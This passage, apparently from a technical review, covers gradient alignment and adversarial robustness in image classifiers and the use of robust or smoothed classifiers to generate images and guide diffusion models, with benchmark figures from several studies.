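| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
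| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four targets produced considerable robustness but lowered clean accuracy. A higher λ made class features clearer in the gradients and the network more robust. Under an ℓ2 attack of twice the size, the network aligned to score differences kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the ℓ2 adversarially trained network. Adding the alignment term to ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy slightly under the ℓ2 attack, from 60.8% to 61.7%, and from 19.6% to 23.5% under the ℓ∞ attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack rose from 2.4% to 25.2%.

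The experiment shows that constraining the gradient's direction can make a network robust, but it is less clear that the gradient has to be meaningful. A logit whose gradient points towards one fixed image everywhere can depend only on the distance to that image, which rules out small fluctuations in all other directions. Any fixed image would have this effect, perhaps even one of random noise. The arbitrary training image did almost as well as the class average against the ℓ2 attack, which fits this explanation. A network aligned to one image of random noise per class would be a useful control.

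Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made an ImageNet transformer more robust by aligning its logit gradients with the edge map of the input photograph. They used the same map for every class, so the target contained no information about the class whose logit was being raised. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 35.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.8%. In principle, the network could have met this target by adding the same function, with a gradient that follows edges, to every logit, which would have left its predictions and robustness unchanged. But the loss gradient, which such a function cannot affect, also came to follow edges, with a correlation of +0.39, so the network evidently did more than that. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. If so, it is enough for the gradient to resemble the outlines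 in a photograph, and it need not show another class.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studied broader kinds of agreement with human vision. It compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks of brain activity, behaviour and engineering tasks, and concluded that different kinds of alignment play different roles in robustness.

Robust networks can also fail a demanding test of alignment. When Salvatore and colleagues followed gradients from random static to 90% confidence, a CIFAR-10 network with 43% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks produced unrecognisable images for all ten classes, while one with 71% accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. The threshold is high, since robust networks typically give only 60 to 70% confidence to real test images that they classify correctly. The search also starts in static and so uses gradients far from any natural image, whereas off-manifold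 robustness describes a network's gradients at natural images.

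## Generating images with smoothed models

Kaur and colleagues generated new images by starting from a random blur with roughly the right colours for the class, then following the same averaged gradient they had used to alter photographs. Starting from random noise is harder, because the search has to build the whole picture and the network has to process inputs unlike its training data. They trained the network on images with added noise and averaged its gradient over noise, both at σ = 0.5.

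### From a random blur to a picture

The procedure for generating an image of class t has three steps.

1. Compute the mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t of the class's training images, treating each image as a list of pixel values.
2. Draw a seed x₀ from the Gaussian N(μ_t, Σ_t).
3. Starting from x₀ instead of a photograph, run the repainting search for the averaged logit of class t, with the same 300 steps, 20 noisy copies per step and budget of 40.

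The seeds follow the recipe of Santurkar and colleagues. A full covariance matrix for 224-by-224 colour images has 22.7 billion entries, so they shrank the images to 56 by 56 pixels before fitting the Gaussian and enlarged the seeds afterwards by repeating pixels. Drawing from this Gaussian amounts to blending the n training images of the class with random weights:

x₀ = μ_t + (1/√n) Σ_i a_i (x_i − μ_t),

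where each a_i is a standard normal number. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, and a blend of that many photographs shows soft patches of colour but no object.

Kaur and colleagues report that the finished images resembled the target class but often lacked global coherence. The solar dish image, for example, showed several overlapping dishes.

The last layers of a ResNet-50 suggest a reason for the repetition. The network computes a list of features h_p at each position p of a 7-by-7 grid, and the logit depends only on their average:

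z_t = b_t + (1/49) Σ_p w_t · h_p,

where w_t and b_t are the weights and offset for class t. A second dish that produces strong features at new grid positions raises the logit just as the first one did. Each h_p depends on a large part of the picture, so training could in principle make overlapping dishes lower the logit. But photographs of several dishes carry the same label as photographs of one, so there is little pressure for this.

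As in the repainting search, each image takes 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes through the network. Researchers usually compute an Inception Score from 50,000 images, which would require 300 million passes in each direction. A standard 90-epoch training run on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 115 million.

### The adversarially trained generator

Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of seed and the same budget of 40, but their adversarially trained network needed only 60 steps with one gradient each. Each image therefore took 60 forward and backward passes, a hundredth of the computation.

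Some of the saving comes from extra computation during training. Adversarial training ran seven PGD steps on every training image for 110 epochs, which added almost a billion passes. Compared with noise training for the same number of epochs, the passes saved during generation make up for this after about 166,000 images. The smoothed generator might also need far fewer passes than its published settings use. One noisy copy per step worked nearly as well as 20 for repainting photographs, and would reduce the total to 300 passes per image.

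The adversarially trained generator had an Inception Score of 259 on ImageNet, higher than BigGAN's but well below the 332 of real photographs. BigGAN's images were slightly larger, so the two generators' scores are not exactly comparable. The ImageNet result looks like an exception, because on CIFAR-10 the same method scored 7.5, behind both BigGAN at 9.2 and an older generator, WGAN-GP, at 8.4.

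The ImageNet network classified only 45% of photographs correctly, close to the 44% for the smoothed network at σ = 1.0, which generated the most coherent objects in 2019. Either method can evidently generate good images of a class without high accuracy.

Santurkar and colleagues also adapted the search to fill in missing patches, turn horses into zebras and sketches into pictures, and enlarge small images. The enlarged images looked sharper than those from ordinary interpolation but scored only slightly higher on the usual pixel-based measure, at 21.53 decibels against 21.30. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations to tell horses from zebras added blue sky when used to produce a horse, apparently because sky helped to separate the two sets of photographs. Following an aligned gradient adds whatever distinguishes the classes, which may not be the object itself. Kaur and colleagues tried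 their smoothed network only on repainting and class generation.

### Why climbing a class score is not sampling

A sampler should produce each kind of image as often as it occurs among real images of the class. Gradient ascent looks for the highest score. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | t) = log P(t | x) + log p(x) − log P(t).

A classifier supplies only log P(t | x), the log probability of the class given the image. The search has no term for log p(x), the plausibility of the image as a whole, unless the logit contains one, as Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured.

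For example, suppose two equally common one-dimensional classes have normal distributions centred at 1 and −1, both with variance 1. Samples from the first class fall mostly between −1 and 3, but its log-odds are 2x, which increase without limit as x grows. Gradient ascent with a distance budget of 40 therefore moves a seed from 1 to 41, where the classifier is almost certain of the first class even though practically none of its samples lie nearby.

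Adding log p(x) would stop the runaway, but every search would then end at exactly 1, the most probable value. Sampling also needs randomness. A standard method, Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

x ← x + (η/2) ∇log p(x | t) + √η ξ,

where η is a small step size and ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The noise stays in the image and keeps the search from settling at the peak. In Kaur and colleagues' procedure the noise serves only to estimate the gradient, so it does not have this effect. Nearly all the variety in their images has to come from the seeds.

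The seed also determines much of each finished image. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the distance between two unrelated photographs is typically 0.25 × √2 × √150,528, or about 137. A budget of 40 is less than a third of that distance, so the finished image largely keeps the seed's broad layout and colours. In effect, the fitted Gaussian generates a crude image and the classifier adds detail.

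The result of ascent also depends on the step size, the number of steps and the budget, because ascent has no target distribution, while a Langevin sampler approaches a definite one as its steps become smaller and more numerous. With a larger budget, ascent could keep raising the logit, perhaps by adding another solar dish.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Pixel ascent can also produce coherent pictures from networks without robust training if the search favours broad shapes. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts an image or text into a list of 512 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how well the inputs match. Small perturbations easily fool CLIP, and ascent on raw pixels gives noise-like patterns.

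Fort and Whitaker instead write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

Each P_r is an r-by-r picture, where r ranges from 1 to 224, and the resize function enlarges it to full size. The tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once. At every step it makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in either direction, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and combines the gradients from three CLIP networks.

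Shifting and adding noise resemble the averaging in randomized smoothing, but the decomposition changes the search more fundamentally. The one-pixel component sets a single colour for the whole image, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 pixels. If those gradients are equal, a step with the same learning rate changes the colour 50,176 times as much through this component as through the finest one. Fine patterns are not amplified this way because their positive and negative parts cancel in the coarse components. The search can still produce any image, but it reaches broad shapes much sooner than static.

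Generating an image with 100 steps, 32 copies and three networks takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, more than in the 2019 procedure. Fort and Whitaker report that this takes seconds on one graphics processor. Their pictures include recognisable volcanoes, city streets and national flags, and the example they analysed has the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of natural images.

The problem with the solar dishes seems to occur here too. CLIP's score, like a classifier's logit, apparently does not fall enough when a subject appears twice. To stop the search from stacking several pictures in one, Fort and Whitaker subtract a fraction of the match with the phrase "multiple exposure". For flags, they also add "cohesive single subject".

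In an ablation, gradient ascent on raw pixels produced adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three networks gave the image some structure, but it lacked coherence until the researchers also added the multi-resolution components. This is close to the missing test of averaging over an ordinary network, and it suggests that averaging alone may not be enough. It is an imperfect substitute because the noise was lighter than in 2019, CLIP is not an ImageNet classifier, and the ablation does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the shifts.

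Direct Ascent Synthesis shows that a network can hold enough information to generate an image without robust training. This does not mean that an ordinary network's pixel gradients are perceptually aligned, because the method's coarse components alter every step. They would turn even a gradient of pure static into soft blotches. Static would not produce recognisable content such as a volcano, however, so that content must come from CLIP. The evidence consists of pictures without quality scores, and Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP networks worked badly for no obvious reason.

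### Diffusion models supply the missing term

Diffusion models offer a more principled remedy, because they follow the score of the data at gradually falling noise levels. In classifier guidance, each step adds the gradient of a classifier's log probability for class t at the noisy image u to the diffusion model's score. By Bayes' rule, the sum is the score of that class's images. The diffusion model thus supplies the plausibility term that gradient ascent lacks. Researchers normally use noise training for the classifier, at the diffusion model's noise levels, and usually don't average its outputs at prediction time.

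Sahu and colleagues extend their guarantee about the classifier's gradient to sample quality. Under the same smoothness conditions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and generated distributions grows at most in proportion to dε, averaged over the steps, where ε² is again the excess cross-entropy and d is the number of pixel values. This bound omits constants, logarithms and the diffusion model's own errors. Sahu and colleagues recommend choosing guidance classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy.

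According to *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an ordinary classifier's prediction on noisy images settles on one class too early, so the gradient almost vanishes and the remaining denoising steps get hardly any guidance.

"Training-free" guidance avoids noisy inputs by applying an ordinary classifier to the denoised estimate E[x | u]. The exact guidance would be

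∇log E[f_t(x) | u],

the gradient of the log of the classifier's average probability over all clean images x that could have produced u. This is a form of smoothing, with realistic images in place of Gaussian noise. The training-free shortcut evaluates the classifier only once, at the average of those images.

The shortcut still filters the gradient, because backpropagation passes through the denoiser. For an ideal denoiser, the gradient with respect to u is

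(1/σ²) Cov[x | u] ∇log f_t(E[x | u]),

where Cov[x | u] is the covariance of the possible clean images. Directions in which those images do not vary, such as most kinds of static, drop out. The filter isn't enough in practice. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, guided an ImageNet diffusion model with an ordinary ResNet-50 and found that the classifier's loss could become low even when the picture failed to show the target bird.

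### Averaging away adversarial directions

Shen and colleagues blame such failures on a lack of smoothness. They apply the Lipschitz bounds from randomized smoothing to a classifier's loss and conclude that classifiers trained on noisy images are smoother and therefore less prone to adversarial gradients.

The conclusion does not follow, because the bounds apply to averages over noise, not to networks trained on noisy images, and they limit only the gradient's length, not its direction. The argument still gives a good reason to expect averaging to make guidance steadier, and a weaker reason to expect it to improve the images.

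During guidance, a method called LGD-MC averages an ordinary network over Gaussian noise, using ten noisy copies of the denoised estimate. In Shen and colleagues' test on text prompts, it had the lowest score of five methods for how well the images matched the text. It scored 24.3, while three methods without noise averaging scored 25.1 to 25.9. Those three also repeated some denoising steps, which may explain their higher scores. Shen and colleagues argue that Gaussian averaging would need an impractically large number of copies for images.

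The paper's own method averages the gradient over ten random augmentations of the denoised estimate, which shift, resize, recolour or partly blank out the image. These augmentations vary the image in far fewer ways than pixel noise does, so a few samples cover the range of variation better. The paper's smoothness theorem for this step assumes that perturbations are added to the image and have a smooth density, which isn't true of shifts and blanked patches.

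Shen and colleagues combined the augmentations with a rule that adapts the step size, and added both to an existing method, FreeDoM. The text-matching score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. On faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved for all three kinds of guidance:

| Guidance | FreeDoM | With augmentations and adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Map of facial regions | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 52.18 | 41.26 |
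| Text | 46.13 | 41.25 |

These figures combine the effects of both changes, so the contribution of averaging alone is unknown. Averaging over ten augmentations raised the time per denoising step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the diffusion model accounts for most of the computation.

In a separate test, Shen and colleagues used the classifiers without a diffusion model. They started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, once towards "cock" and once towards "goldfinch". An ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. When they averaged its gradient over ten augmentations, the colour and shape of the bird began to emerge. A noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the target, apparently without averaging.

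This last case provides a combination missing from the 2019 comparison, and it supports the view that noise training matters more than averaging. However, the classifier differed from the 2019 network in an important way, because it had trained on many noise levels and took the noise level as an input, which the researchers lowered step by step. The evidence also covers only two classes, judged by eye.

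*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* averages over time instead of over copies. It keeps a running average v of the guidance gradients g, updated at each denoising step by

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g.

The noisy image changes at every step, so v averages the gradient over roughly the last 100 noisy images. On small pictures of faces, guidance by an ordinary classifier with this average and the denoised estimate reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 13.9 to real images of the target class. This was better than guidance by a noise-trained classifier, which the paper calls "robust". Without the average and the denoised estimate, the ordinary classifier disrupted the process so much that it produced no images.

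On a set of synthetic sports-ball pictures, the same combination raised the share of images that the guiding classifier labelled as baseballs from 30% to 91%. The distance to the full dataset worsened from 54 to 70, which is partly expected when a generator makes only one of three kinds of ball.

A classifier therefore doesn't need noise training to guide a diffusion model well. Noise training still shapes the gradient, though, because the gradient passes through the diffusion model, which is itself trained on noisy images.

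### Smoothed or adversarially trained networks

The direct comparisons between adversarially trained and noise-trained classifiers are visual. Kaur and colleagues presented side-by-side pictures in 2019. In the 1,000-step test, Shen and colleagues judged the adversarially trained classifier's images markedly more vivid, and they expect that adding adversarial training to guidance classifiers would improve the samples. Neither study scored the two kinds of classifier on image generation.

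Training can also combine both methods. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) guides a diffusion model with an adversarially trained classifier that takes the noise level into account.

Many diffusion systems now use no classifier. In classifier-free guidance, which Sahu and colleagues describe as a popular alternative, one diffusion model learns to denoise both with and without being given the class. The difference between its two estimates replaces the classifier's gradient.

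Some recent systems do rely on a robust network's gradients or features, and two from 2026 use adversarial training. One of them, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, improves a flow model, a generator that moves noise towards images along a learned path. The researchers ran the flow backwards from real images and trained a classifier to tell points on these backward paths from points on the generator's own paths. The classifier's gradient nudges generated samples towards the backward paths, which lead to real images. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra correction steps helped only inconsistently.

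On CIFAR-10, one correction with this classifier improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 4.34 to 3.57. A network trained to estimate the score of the data directly did slightly better, at 3.45, and needed one network evaluation per correction instead of the classifier's two. The researchers used the score network for their larger experiment on ImageNet.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* produces counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. It measures how far apart two images are by comparing the internal features that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 computes for each, while an image generator keeps the pictures realistic. The ResNet-50 does not supply the class score, and the classifier being explained is an ordinary one.

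Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one made the transitions between two images fade and jump. On animal faces, the full method reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best earlier method tested. Part of that lead may come from starting the search with a path to a real image of the target class, while the earlier methods start only from the original picture.
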